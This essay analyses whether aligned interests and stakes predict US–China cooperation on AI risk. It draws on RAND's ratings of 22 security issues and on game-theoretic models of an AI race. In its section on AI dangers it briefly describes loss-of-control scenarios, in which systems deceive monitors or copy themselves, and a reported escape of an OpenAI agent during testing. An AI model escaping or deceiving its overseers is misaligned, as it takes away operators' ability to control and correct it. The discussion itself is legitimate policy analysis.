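# Shared interests and stakes as predictors of US–China cooperation on AI risk

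## Cooperation between rivals and the two predictors

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and compete hard over it. People in or close to both governments have also named dangers from AI that would hurt both countries. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, science and technology adviser to President Donald Trump, said he wanted to talk with China about "avoiding shared risks". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing listed cyberattacks carried out with AI, biological misuse, major model failures and loss of human control as such risks. Both remarks appear in ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). If the two countries fear some of the same things, should we expect them to act together?

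Analysts who forecast cooperation between rival states often begin by asking how far the two sides want the same outcome and how much the issue matters to each. Both predictors make sense up to a point, but AI is a hard case for them because an AI accident could hurt both states, while a lead in AI would benefit only one.

### Harmony, discord and cooperation

In the study of international politics, "cooperation" has a narrower meaning than countries getting along. *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) distinguishes it from harmony, in which each government follows its own interest without regard for anyone else, and its policies happen to help the others reach their goals. The classic example of harmony is the idealised market of the classical economists, where all the traders look after themselves and everyone ends up better off without having to adjust, persuade or even communicate.

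Two governments cooperate when they adjust policies that would otherwise conflict, until each regards the other's conduct as a help, or at least less of a hindrance. If neither tries to adjust and each blames the other for standing in its way, the result is discord. On this account, cooperation is a response to actual or expected conflict, and two states whose interests matched completely would already be in harmony and would not need it.

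Cooperation also doesn't require a treaty or much goodwill. A government can shift its policy towards another's preferences without bargaining. Keohane cites crisis studies and game experiments in which threats mixed with promises worked better than persuasion alone. Cooperation therefore means that states change what they do to meet each other's aims, whether through parallel steps or joint work.

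The distinction matters for AI because it is easy to count the wrong things as cooperation. If an American company trains its model to refuse when a user asks for help in making a pathogen, that is harmony. The refusal protects people in China too, since an epidemic would cross the border, but the company has its own reasons for it and would do the same if China did not exist. American limits on the sale of advanced chips are a plain case of discord, because Beijing regards them as an obstacle to its development and holds Washington responsible. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel would amount to cooperation once each side used it to pass on warnings that it would otherwise have kept to itself.

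### Alignment of interests and stakes

Keohane's everyday example is trade between friendly countries. A hypothetical steel trade illustrates this. One country makes steel cheaply and sells it to the other. Builders and car makers in the importing country like the low price, while its steelworkers fear for their jobs and ask for a tariff. Both governments want the trade to continue, but they disagree about how much steel should cross the border and on what terms.

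Alignment of interests is how far two states want the same outcome on an issue. Stakes are how much the issue matters to a state, from peripheral to vital for its survival. On steel, the two countries' interests partly align. Their stakes may differ a good deal, because steel will matter more to an exporter with whole towns that depend on the mills than to an importer with a small steel industry in a few districts. Neither country's survival depends on steel, so the stakes are well below the top of the scale for both.

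In writing on AI, "alignment" usually refers to the technical task of making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. From here on, it always refers to the alignment of states' interests.

Cohen, Treyger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Little in Common*, which summarises a study of 22 security issues by the American research organisation RAND, that states cooperate out of self-interest, so they are more likely to cooperate when their interests are closer. They add that cooperation also depends on how much the issue matters to each country. Both predictors are also practical to use, because an outsider can estimate them from strategy documents, speeches and the work of regional specialists, without knowing what leaders say in private.

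The same researchers use the term "trade space" for the set of issues, or parts of issues, on which rivals could reach a deal. "Trade" here means bargaining rather than commerce. Cohen and colleagues see little hope of any agreement between Washington and Beijing on the final status of Taiwan, for example, but they think the two might still work together to prevent an accidental conflict over the island. A forecast for Taiwan as a whole would miss that smaller possibility. A forecast for AI as a whole could miss similar ones, since "AI" covers everything from chatbots for children to missile targeting.

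Keohane's trade example also suggests that aligned interests don't guarantee cooperation. Even where every country would benefit overall from open trade, he expects discord at first. Some industries have to bear the costs of adjusting, so they press their governments for protection, which shifts those costs abroad. Countries can therefore miss out on large common benefits because they haven't agreed on who should bear the costs.

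### Shared danger and advantage

Closer alignment of interests should mean more cooperation, but the definition of stakes doesn't imply a direction. A government that cares intensely about an issue may be desperate for a deal or may refuse to compromise, and a single rating of "high" covers both.

The stakes can be divided into shared danger, which is what both sides would lose together, and advantage, which is what one side gains at the other's expense. In a trade war over steel, the shared danger is that both countries end up poorer, and the advantage is ending up with the mills. Outer space, an example from the RAND work, is harder. The United States, China and Russia all have an interest in dealing with debris that threatens spaceflight, but all three also want to use space freely for military purposes and to deny that use to their adversaries. Cohen and colleagues conclude that future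 cooperation there may be limited. Both the shared danger and the potential advantage are large, so an analyst who knew only that space matters greatly to all three countries could not tell which will prevail.

One would expect the two parts to have opposite effects. Where a state mainly faces a shared danger, caring more gives it more reason to make concessions for a deal, because beating its rival would not protect it from that danger. Where it mainly sees an advantage to win or keep, caring more gives it a reason to hold out. Keohane describes a mild version of the second attitude, in which governments may want "positional goods" such as high status, which a country enjoys only by ranking above others. They may therefore turn down a deal that benefits everyone if it helps the others more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains, meaning what a state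 gains compared with its rival rather than in absolute terms.

With AI, a single decision can affect both the risk two countries share and the competition between them. A government that makes its companies test a new model for three more months lowers the chance of an accident that might hurt both countries, but it also gives the rival's companies three months to catch up. Two governments could agree completely about the danger of an accident and still each prefer that the other wait.

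### What there is to fear

A series of reports that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, provides a common vocabulary for the dangers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. China is among the countries that nominated members of the panel advising on the report, but the United States is not on the panel's list.

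Misuse, which the report calls malicious use, is when people use AI to do harm. The most serious example is help with making biological weapons. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

Malfunctions are failures of the system itself. They range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on severe cases, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, for instance by deceiving monitors or copying themselves to other machines, and a tendency to use that ability harmfully. People would also have to deploy them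 in settings that gave them the access and opportunity to do damage.

Systemic risks arise from the spread of AI through the economy and society, even when each system works as intended. Bengio and colleagues report early signs that employers want fewer junior workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

Loss of control, at least in its severe forms, comes closest to a pure shared danger, because a system that nobody controls gives its home country no useful lead. But a government responds to a danger only as far as it believes in it, and experts disagree widely. Bengio and colleagues cite some who consider such scenarios implausible and others who consider human extinction a possible outcome. In their February 2026 report, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. Events have since made the subject less abstract. In *Beijing and Washington Can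 Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human intervention) reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An openly available model from the Chinese firm Z.ai helped contain it.

Chinese specialists also take the subject seriously. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) treats loss of control over highly autonomous systems as central to its category of catastrophic and existential risks. The three led a largely Chinese group whose contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Baidu. The group adds that the conditions that could trigger these risks are still poorly understood. Its findings are those of scholars and do not commit the Chinese government. The paper also deliberately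 excludes military uses of AI, so it bears on the shared danger but reveals very little about how much China values an advantage.

The United States and China share an interest in preventing only some kinds of AI misuse. A terrorist with a pathogen threatens everyone, but Bengio and colleagues also list state-linked attackers among those who use AI in cyber operations, and one government's successful intrusion is another's loss. Xiao, deputy director of a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, borrows the three categories to propose an agenda for talks between Washington and Beijing, and limits the first, misuse, to non-state actors. This is sensible diplomacy, but it leaves out the kind of misuse on which the two governments' interests conflict.

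Xiao suggests that systemic risks may be the least sensitive subject and so the easiest place to show goodwill. That may well be right, but they are easy partly because neither side would have to change much. Both countries worry about jobs and about children's use of AI, and each can act at home without waiting for the other. Talks on these subjects might be friendly and productive without showing much about what either government would give up if a concession hurt its interests.

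### The rivalry

Xiao calls the United States and China "the world's two leading AI powers", and the gap between them has narrowed. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Xiao writes, people in Silicon Valley were shocked at how close Chinese models had come to American ones. People in Washington then argued over whether Chinese firms had trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Trump has repeatedly said that "whoever wins AI, wins", ABC News reported. Beijing accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly.

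The main American instrument is control over chips. Training and running advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the restrictions to 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China. In December 2025, however, Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, could sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for that class of chip case by case.

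In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again, closing a gap that had let Chinese companies rent time in data centres abroad on top Nvidia processors they could not legally buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), the new restriction came as Trump was preparing for talks with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The two men met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that did not resolve the disputes over AI chips and export controls. Leaders can evidently be on good terms in the same week that their countries compete hard over the means of building AI.

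### The evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether alignment of interests and stakes can predict what the United States and China will do about AI. RAND's researchers applied the method to 22 security issues and recorded their judgments in a form that others can inspect. Formal theory shows when common interests lead to a deal and when they don't. Some older forecasts of cooperation can now be checked against events, and in the Cold War bitter rivals did reach agreements on dangerous technology. The evidence on AI itself includes official texts, surveys, analysts' assessments of particular issues, and the record of dealings between Washington and Beijing since 2023. That record is the most directly relevant evidence, but it is still very short.

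## RAND's study of 22 security issues

The strategy section at US Air Force headquarters commissioned RAND, as part of its 2020 research programme, to examine where the United States could still cooperate with China and Russia. The Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy had named competition between states, rather than terrorism, as the country's main security concern, but it still allowed for some cooperation with competitors.

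The researchers finished the study in September 2020. RAND published it unrevised in 2023, after the United States had left Afghanistan and Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The study is therefore dated on relations with Russia, but readers can now check its forecasts against later events.

RAND published the results in four volumes. *Vanishing Trade Space* gives the findings of the whole project. *Assessing the Prospects for Great Power Cooperation in the Indo-Pacific* covers seven issues, and *Assessing the Prospects for Great Power Cooperation in Europe* covers another seven, two of them in the Middle East. Cohen, Kepe and colleagues (2023) cover the remaining eight in *Assessing the Prospects for Great Power Cooperation in the Global Commons*. By "global commons" they mean outer space, cyberspace, and the seas and airspace outside any state's territory, along with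 aims that most governments profess, such as preventing nuclear arms races.

### From American aims to a list of issues

The team drew its list from American strategy documents, chiefly the 2017 National Security Strategy and the 2018 defence strategy, with advice from its Air Force sponsors. Cohen and colleagues give four criteria for the global commons issues. Each issue had to appear in several US documents, have outlasted a change of president, involve the armed forces, and not overlap much with the regional volumes. The Air Force's priorities then helped to settle the final list. AI is not on it, and the closest issue is the openness of cyberspace.

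Some American objectives offered no prospect of cooperation. Russia was not going to help prevent Russian aggression in the Baltic states, for example. The team therefore reworded some objectives as broader issues. This one became "Baltic security", on which the two sides might find some agreement. Other objectives kept their American wording, including "promoting and preserving regional alliances" in the Indo-Pacific, although those alliances are American and Beijing sees them as an obstacle at best.

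The researchers had planned to interview officials and experts in eight countries, including China and Russia. They wanted to learn what the Chinese and Russian governments thought beyond their public talking points, and to compare that with what experts elsewhere had seen them do. COVID-19 ended the travel after one trip, to Israel and Jordan, where the team spoke to about two dozen diplomats, officers and analysts about the Middle East, especially Syria. Telephone interviews brought the total above 40. The team otherwise relied on official documents and on scholarly and policy writing in English, Chinese and Russian.

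Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that these sources don't fully make up for the lost fieldwork. The loss matters most for China, because nobody on the team got to Beijing to find out how far the public statements reflected what officials wanted.

### How the team rated each issue

Cohen and colleagues rate alignment of interests as "yes", "mixed" or "no". An issue gets a "yes" when a competitor's official documents and public statements support interests that largely overlap with American ones, and a "no" when they do not. It gets a "mixed" when the interests overlap only in part, when official statements contradict one another, or when a government uses words that resemble the American position but plainly means something else by them. This last criterion lets the analysts discount lip service, but only when it is easy to spot.

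The global commons volume uses a slightly different rule. A country gets a "no" only if its statements support aims adverse to American ones, and "not applicable" if it has said almost nothing on the subject.

A state's stakes are "high" if the issue is vital to its survival, or if its defence or foreign policy documents or official statements mention the issue as a core security concern. They are "medium" if the issue touches what the state regards as its sphere of influence, or its key allies, partners or economic relationships, without directly threatening its survival. They are "low" if the issue is peripheral and receives little attention from leaders or in official documents.

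The team rated stakes only for China and Russia. Because every issue came from American strategy documents, the researchers could reasonably assume that the United States cared about all of them, but they did not rate how much it cared or what it would have conceded for a deal. Forecasts of cooperation based on these ratings would therefore lack comparable information about the United States.

The global commons volume adds a variable for bargaining. A country gets a "yes" if it has held an official, meaningful dialogue with the United States on the issue and a "no" if it has not. "Mixed" means that the dialogue has been limited, for example because one side refuses to discuss part of the subject or because the talks are only between unofficial experts (Track II dialogue). The volume's summary table omits bargaining and shows overall ratings only for alignment, stakes and cooperation.

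The other variables should help to predict cooperation, which is rated high, medium or low. "High" means that a state will make a serious effort, or make sacrifices, to achieve a shared goal. "Medium" means that it sends mixed signals, perhaps by negotiating and then failing to follow through, or by cooperating in some areas and not in others. "Low" means that the analysts see no sign that it will commit substantial resources. A government could therefore earn a medium rating by signing an agreement and then delaying carrying it out.

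### Three ratings up close

On North Korea's nuclear weapons, Cohen and colleagues rate both China and Russia "yes" for alignment and "medium" for stakes. Many analysts believe both would prefer a North Korea without the bomb, and both have backed UN sanctions against it. But the researchers note that the two governments have often delayed sanctions, weakened their wording and enforced them unevenly, often only under heavy American pressure. Both seem to care more about stability than about disarming Pyongyang. The researchers rate China "medium" for cooperation and Russia "low". They see the most promise in a narrow task, with the United States and China jointly securing North Korea's weapons if the regime collapsed.

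The "yes" rating here is debatable. If China and Russia endorse denuclearisation but put stability first, their stated position is closer to the American one than their aims are, and the team's own rules allow a "mixed" rating in that case.

All three governments also say they oppose nuclear arms races, so China and Russia again get a "yes". Russia's stakes are high and its cooperation rating is medium. Moscow and Washington had decades of experience with arms control, but also decades of distrust and a growing list of American complaints about Russian violations. At the time of the study, they had not yet extended New START, the treaty that capped their long-range nuclear weapons. The researchers expected an extension to preserve some stability, and they also saw a common interest in keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. China, with medium stakes, gets only a "low" for cooperation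 despite its stated opposition to arms races, because it had been reluctant to join arms control talks at all.

Cyberspace is the issue closest to AI. China and Russia both get "mixed" for alignment and "high" for stakes. According to Cohen and colleagues, both countries see control over cyberspace as vital to their survival and as a cheap, powerful weapon against the United States. The three countries disagree fundamentally about how to govern it. The researchers call the prospects for cooperation dim and expect it to have significant downsides, yet they rate China's cooperation "medium" and Russia's "low". They discuss the two countries briefly and in similar terms, and don't explain the difference in ratings.

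The ratings for outer space make the cyberspace result more puzzling. Russia and China again both have mixed alignment and high stakes, but this time Russia gets "medium" for cooperation and China "low". Russia's long partnership with the United States on the International Space Station probably raised its rating.

The widest gap is between China's cooperation ratings on promoting global stability and on keeping the Arctic free of militarisation. China has a "yes" for alignment and "low" stakes on both issues, but its cooperation rating is "high" on global stability, the only "high" for cooperation in the study, and "low" on the Arctic. Cohen and colleagues point to China's growing part in peacekeeping on the first issue, while China has limited influence over Arctic policy. The analysts clearly considered more than alignment and stakes, and some of these other factors appear in their discussion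 of obstacles.

### Obstacles and side effects

In this framework, an obstacle is something that blocks cooperation even where interests overlap. Cohen and colleagues identify eight obstacles and rank them by how hard they expect each one to be to remove. They acknowledge that the ranking rests on reasoning, since nobody can know how strong an obstacle is until governments try to overcome it.

The easiest obstacle to overcome is a lack of immediacy, because leaders can decide to make an issue a priority. Legal constraints and limits on a state's capability or organisation are the next easiest, because governments can change the law, spend money differently or reorganise, though democracies may find this harder than autocracies. In the global commons volume, the team examined legal limits only for the United States and its allies, so it provides little evidence on whether Chinese law would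 be an obstacle.

Issue linkage arises when a deal the two sides could make becomes tied to a dispute they cannot settle. Definitions become an obstacle when the two sides use the same word for different things, as when the United States and Russia disagree about who is a terrorist. The researchers think negotiators can handle both, partly by narrowing the subject of the talks.

Two harder obstacles depend on people outside the negotiations. One is audience costs, the political support that leaders lose at home by working with a rival. The other is third parties with different interests whose consent matters. For instance, Russia might help calm the conflict between Serbia and Kosovo, but in RAND's account this depends on whether Serbia first seeks American help.

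Distrust is the hardest of the eight obstacles. Cohen and colleagues thought it was growing and expected it to make all the others harder to overcome. They judged that international institutions, which ought to help, had so far failed to do so. Unlike the other obstacles, distrust concerns what each side believes about the other, so no law, budget or negotiating agenda can remove it directly.

RAND's researchers also considered whether cooperation would be worth having. Beyond its direct results, a deal can have what they call second-order effects. A deal with Russia might affect the US rivalry with China, the partnership between Moscow and Beijing, other American aims, and other countries, for better or worse. For example, if Washington stopped opposing Russian arms sales to India, India would become a stronger military competitor to China, but the United States would undermine its own sanctions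 on Russia.

Cohen and colleagues found little sign that trust from one cooperative success makes the next easier, as some advocates hope, though they accept that this can happen. Joint work against piracy and terrorism may have eased friction on those subjects without improving relations more widely. They also found few "wedge" issues, on which a deal with one rival would strain its partnership with the other. Allies might welcome an agreement between great powers as an easing of tension, or see it as a sign that Washington was abandoning them.

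Second-order effects are a reason for forecasters to be cautious about both predictors. Two governments may want the same thing and care about it a great deal, but one may still refuse a deal because it would upset an ally or help an adversary elsewhere.

### The ratings, counted

The ratings below come from Cohen and colleagues. Each cell gives alignment, stakes and cooperation, in that order.

| Issue | China | Russia |
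|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, open order in the Indo-Pacific | Mixed, high, low | Mixed, medium, low |
| Regional alliances in the Indo-Pacific | No, high, low | Mixed, medium, low |
| Ties with Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam | No, medium, low | Mixed, low, low |
| China and Taiwan | No, high, low | Mixed, low, low |
| North Korea's nuclear weapons | Yes, medium, medium | Yes, medium, low |
| Terrorism in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia | Mixed, low, low | Mixed, low, medium |
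| India's orientation | Mixed, medium, low | No, medium, low |
| Middle East stability and peace | Mixed, medium, medium | Mixed, medium, medium |
| Iran and its proxies | Mixed, medium, medium | Mixed, medium, medium |
| NATO, Russia and the wider Euro-Atlantic area | Mixed, low, N/A | Mixed, high, medium |
| The Baltic states | Mixed, low, N/A | Mixed, high, medium |
| The Balkans | Mixed, low, N/A | Mixed, medium, low |
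| Turkey's orientation | No, low, low | Mixed, medium, low |
| Ukraine's future | Mixed, low, N/A | Mixed, high, medium |
| Access to space | Mixed, high, low | Mixed, high, medium |
| International organised crime | Mixed, low, medium | Mixed, low, low |
| Violent extremist groups | Mixed, low, low | Mixed, high, medium |
| Global stability | Yes, low, high | Mixed, medium, medium |
| Access to air and sea | Mixed, medium, medium | Mixed, medium, medium |
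| Nuclear arms races | Yes, medium, low | Yes, high, medium |
| Militarisation of the Arctic | Yes, low, low | No, high, low |
| Openness of cyberspace | Mixed, high, medium | Mixed, high, low |

Each case pairs one country with one issue. Excluding the four marked N/A, there are 40 cases, and cooperation is medium or high in 18 of them. They divide as follows.

| Group | Cases | Medium or high cooperation |
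|---|---|---|
| Alignment "no" | 6 | 0 |
| Alignment "mixed" | 28 | 15 |
| Alignment "yes" | 6 | 3 |
| China, high stakes | 5 | 1 |
| China, medium stakes | 7 | 4 |
| China, low stakes | 6 | 2 |
| Russia, high stakes | 8 | 6 |
| Russia, medium stakes | 10 | 4 |
| Russia, low stakes | 4 | 1 |

Opposed interests appear to rule out cooperation. None of the six "no" cases is rated above low for cooperation. If the 18 medium and high ratings were assigned at random among the 40 cases, there would be only about a one-in-fifty chance that none went to these six.

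Shared interests make less difference than one would expect. Half of the six issues rated "yes" for shared interests had medium or high cooperation, as did about half of those rated "mixed". Six cases could easily be too few to reveal a modest advantage for "yes", but on these figures, knowing that two countries' aims are not opposed helps predict cooperation much more than knowing that they agree.

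The relationship between stakes and cooperation differs by country. For Russia, cooperation becomes more likely as the stakes rise, from one of four cases at low stakes to six of eight at high stakes. For China, it is most likely at medium stakes and least likely at high ones. The totals for the two countries are 7 of 13 cases at high stakes, 8 of 17 at medium and 3 of 10 at low. This mild tendency for cooperation to rise with the stakes would mislead anyone making a forecast about China. The gap between the two countries at high stakes could be partly luck. If the seven medium ratings for cooperation fell at random among the 13 high-stakes cases, China would get one or none about one time in twelve.

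The gap may arise because some issues involve a shared danger and others a contest for advantage. On Euro-Atlantic security, the Baltic and Ukraine, Cohen and colleagues found Russia and the West far apart on the main question but saw a common interest in preventing escalation. Nuclear arms races also threaten both sides. These four are among the six issues on which Russia combines high stakes with medium cooperation. On alliances and the regional order in Asia, the researchers saw China and the United States mainly competing for power and influence. But this explanation was formed after seeing the ratings, and it fits Taiwan badly. An accidental war over the island would be a disaster for both countries, yet the rating for cooperation is low.

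### Why the count is not a test

In RAND's study, one team assigned all the ratings, drawing on the same documents and expert writing. An analyst who has concluded that Beijing will never help to preserve American alliances is likely to read its statements as a "no" on alignment and to rate its willingness to cooperate as "low". The cooperation column also records the team's judgment of potential, so even a perfect match between the columns would mainly show that the analysts were consistent. To test the two predictors properly, analysts would need to rate alignment and stakes without knowing how cooperation had turned out, then compare their ratings with a separate record of what states did.

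The definitions also overlap. A high cooperation rating requires effort towards a shared goal, which a country with opposed aims can hardly have, so the rating rules nearly guarantee part of the result.

The wording of the issues also limits what the count shows. Four of the six "no" cases are about which side other countries will take: American alliances in Asia, ties with three Southeast Asian states, Turkey's orientation and India's. On such questions, one country's gain is largely its rival's loss. RAND describes the Indian issue in the Indo-Pacific volume as deepening America's own ties with India, which makes a rival's refusal to help even less surprising. The count shows that states don't cooperate in contests for influence, which is a narrower and less interesting finding than it first appears to be.

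Taiwan and the Baltic show how much the results can depend on how an issue is labelled. Cohen and colleagues see room only for preventing an accidental clash in both places, yet they give Russia "mixed" and "medium" on the Baltic, and China "no" and "low" on Taiwan. The difference may be justified, since Beijing's claim to the island leaves very little to discuss. But if they had rated the three European issues with high stakes for Russia as strictly as they rated Taiwan, Russia's total at high stakes would have fallen from six in eight to three in eight, and most of the contrast with China would have disappeared.

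The results also differ between volumes. Among cases with "mixed" alignment, only 1 of 8 in the Indo-Pacific has medium cooperation, compared with 14 of 20 elsewhere. The three powers may find it harder to work together in Asia. But different groups within the RAND team wrote the regional volumes, and one group may have rated the issues more strictly than another. Independent ratings by a second set of analysts would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the methods section of the global commons volume mentions none.

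Some other disputable choices matter less. Moving North Korea from "yes" to "mixed" for both countries would leave cooperation in 2 of 4 "yes" cases and 16 of 30 "mixed" ones, so the two rates would still be similar. Russia's stakes in global stability are medium in the summary of the whole study but low in the global commons volume. Using the low rating changes Russia's totals to 3 of 9 at medium stakes and 2 of 5 at low stakes, and does not change the high-stakes row.

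The four N/A cases, all concerning China in Europe, are more of a problem. Cohen and colleagues thought it highly implausible that Beijing would want to cooperate there but chose not to rate its cooperation "low". If they had, China's record at low stakes would be 2 of 10, the same as its record at high stakes. China would then be cooperating mostly on issues of middling importance, a pattern that no theory in the study predicts.

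The team judged alignment from public statements, which even careful and independent analysts would have had trouble doing. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that most countries want to look like responsible powers, so they easily express willingness on broad subjects, and that a state may agree in general and then refuse to move on the details. The team had planned interviews in China and Russia to learn what lay behind such language, but these were abandoned. A government gives up less by endorsing a broad issue than a narrow one, which may be one reason why a "yes" predicts so little in the ratings.

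The study also measures alignment only against American aims. A "no" for China means that Beijing doesn't want what Washington wants, and there is no matching list of Chinese aims rated by how far Washington supports them. A list of American aims would leave out some possible bargains, such as those in which the United States helps China with something China cares about in exchange for something else. China's low ratings may therefore partly reflect the fact that Americans chose the questions.

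### Broad issues and narrow deals

Most of the cooperation RAND's researchers found was narrow. Cohen and colleagues report that in the global commons it mostly meant civilian projects or deconfliction (keeping rival forces out of each other's way). They suggest that cooperation may be possible on issues that are not central to the powers' security, but their ratings of whole issues do not support this. In the global commons, they rate cooperation as medium or high in 4 of 7 cases with high stakes and 5 of 9 with lower stakes, nearly the same share.

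The suggestion makes more sense when applied to parts of issues. Russia's stakes in space are high because of satellites and weapons, but much of its cooperation has been on civilian projects such as the space station. The stakes rating covers the whole issue while the cooperation rating may cover only part of it, so comparing the two provides little evidence about whether states cooperate on what matters most to them.

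RAND's recommendations partly reflect this. Cohen and colleagues advise the US government to divide the 22 issues into narrower topics, focus on the global commons and the Middle East, and treat cooperation as a means to American ends. They want the armed forces to prioritise avoiding clashes and limiting escalation. They also want the Air Force and Space Force to expand arrangements for keeping aircraft apart and to communicate more about space debris. The global commons volume also recommends more work with China and Russia against drug trafficking and more opportunities for dialogue on nuclear weapons.

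Most of these proposals concern a specific danger or nuisance that both sides want to reduce, and few require either side to give up a military advantage. They are also much smaller than the issues the team rated, and the study has no separate ratings for such proposals.

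## What theory says about shared interests and high stakes

In RAND's ratings, Russia's cooperation tended to rise with the stakes, while China's was rarest where the stakes were highest. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives some reason to expect such mixed results. An invented example with simple numbers shows how shared danger pushes a government toward cooperation while the prospect of an advantage pushes it away.

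### A race with a shared danger

Suppose two states are developing frontier AI. Each can either race or restrain itself, for example by testing every new model for longer. They choose at the same time, without seeing what the other does.

If both states show restraint, each gets 50 points, which stand for everything its government values. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 10, and there is a 5% chance of a disaster that costs each of them D points. If both race, neither gains a lead, so each gets 40, and the chance of disaster rises to 20%. The table gives each state's expected payoff, which is its points minus D times the probability of disaster.

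| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 50 | 10 − 0.05D |
| Race | 80 − 0.05D | 40 − 0.20D |

If the other state shows restraint, racing brings 30 extra points and a 5% chance of losing D. Racing is better as long as 0.05D is less than 30, which means D is below 600. If the other state is already racing, joining in also brings 30 extra points, but it raises the chance of losing D by 15 percentage points. Racing is then better only if 0.15D is less than 30, which means D is below 200.

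When D is below 200, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. With D at 100, each gets 20 points instead of 50.

When D is between 200 and 600, each state prefers to race if the other restrains and to restrain if the other races. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. With D at 400, a lone racer gets 60, the state that holds back gets −10, and each gets −40 if both race. Each state wants the other to be the one that holds back. Both have a reason to look reckless, because a state that convinces its rival it will race no matter what gets the 60.

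Above 600, restraint is always the better choice. Keohane calls this harmony, and neither state needs a treaty, an inspector or any trust in the other. A forecaster who looked only for agreements might find none and wrongly conclude that the two states were failing to deal with the danger.

If governments came to believe that a lead in AI would decide wars, the prize for racing alone might rise from 80 to 120. Racing against a restrained rival would then bring 70 extra points instead of 30, so it would remain the better choice until D reached 1,400. The lower threshold would stay at 200, because the payoffs would not change for a state whose rival is already racing.

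Danger and prize can also grow together. When the danger (D) is 700 and the prize is 80, both states restrain. Suppose AI turns out to be more powerful than anyone thought, so that D rises to 1,300 and the prize to 120. The danger has nearly doubled and the prize has grown by only half, but racing against a restrained rival now yields 55 points, while restraint yields 50, so higher stakes do not bring more restraint in this case.

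The thresholds come from invented numbers, but the directions are general. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is more likely when each side has little to gain by exploiting the other and little to lose by being exploited. It is also more likely when mutual cooperation brings large benefits, when mutual non-cooperation is harmful, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. The harm from mutual non-cooperation includes the shared danger, and the gain from exploiting the other side is the advantage.

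### When one side fears the disaster less

So far both states have assigned D the same value. Real governments have to estimate it, and their estimates may differ. Suppose one estimates the loss from a disaster at 700 and the other at 300.

The worried state shows restraint whatever its rival does, because 700 is above the upper threshold. The other state expects this and races, because it estimates that racing yields 65 points and restraint only 50. Taking the danger more seriously therefore leaves the worried state with a bad result, −25 by its own estimate, but racing as well would lower that to −100.

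If the true loss is 700, the racing state has also made a mistake, because its expected payoff is 45, less than it would get from mutual restraint. The worried government therefore has good reason to share its evidence, even with a rival. But a government that merely wanted its rival to slow down would give much the same warnings, so the rival has grounds to discount them.

A high average level of concern doesn't solve this. Estimates of 1,000 and 300 average 650, which is above the threshold, but the less worried state still races. The perceived stakes have to match at a high level, because if both governments put D at 100, they both race even though they agree.

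A forecaster therefore needs to know what each government believes, but public statements are an imperfect guide. A government that describes the danger in alarming terms shows its rival that it will probably hold back, which makes racing safer for the rival, so officials who are privately frightened may have a reason to sound calm.

### Why security is a hard case

States sometimes restrain themselves more than their immediate interests require. Political scientists call the principles, rules and norms that sustain this restraint a "regime". Jervis later argued that regimes are harder to build in security than in economic affairs because security is often inherently competitive, mistakes can be fatal, and states have trouble telling how much security they have or need.

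Jervis's example of success was the Concert of Europe. After Napoleon's defeat, each great power moderated its ambitions because it expected the others to do the same. The precedent is discouraging because such arrangements have tended to follow a major war against a state that threatened to dominate the rest. Jervis didn't think American–Soviet relations qualified. The two superpowers showed restraint, but he thought it followed quite directly from each side's power and interests, so a change in either could end it.

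Jervis also saw that a shared wish to avoid all-out war can be a weakness. Since either side can prevent the war by backing down, each is tempted to leave that to the other. The same thing happens in the game when D is between 200 and 600. Both states fear the disaster, so each can try to exploit the other's fear.

One reply is that "security" is too broad a category, and Jervis partly conceded this. He thought the degree of conflict mattered more than the subject, and that some security issues cause less conflict than some economic ones. On AI, Washington and Beijing fight constantly over chip sales, which are a commercial issue, but have little to fight about in keeping terrorists from making a pathogen, which is a security issue.

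### Repeated dealings

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), explain much of the cooperation and discord in world politics by how far states share interests, how many players there are, and the "shadow of the future", meaning the weight that states give to later dealings. Governments rarely deal with each other only once, and those that expect to meet again can each hold back for as long as the other does.

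Suppose D is 100, which makes a single round of the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the two states play repeatedly. A state that races while the other restrains gets 75 instead of 50, gaining 25 in that round. If the other state then races in every later round, the first gets 20 instead of 50, losing 30 each time. This threat is enough to keep both states restrained if each government values the next round at least 45% as much as the present one. Raising the prize from 80 to 120 raises this threshold to 68%, so governments must be more patient to sustain restraint when the prize is larger.

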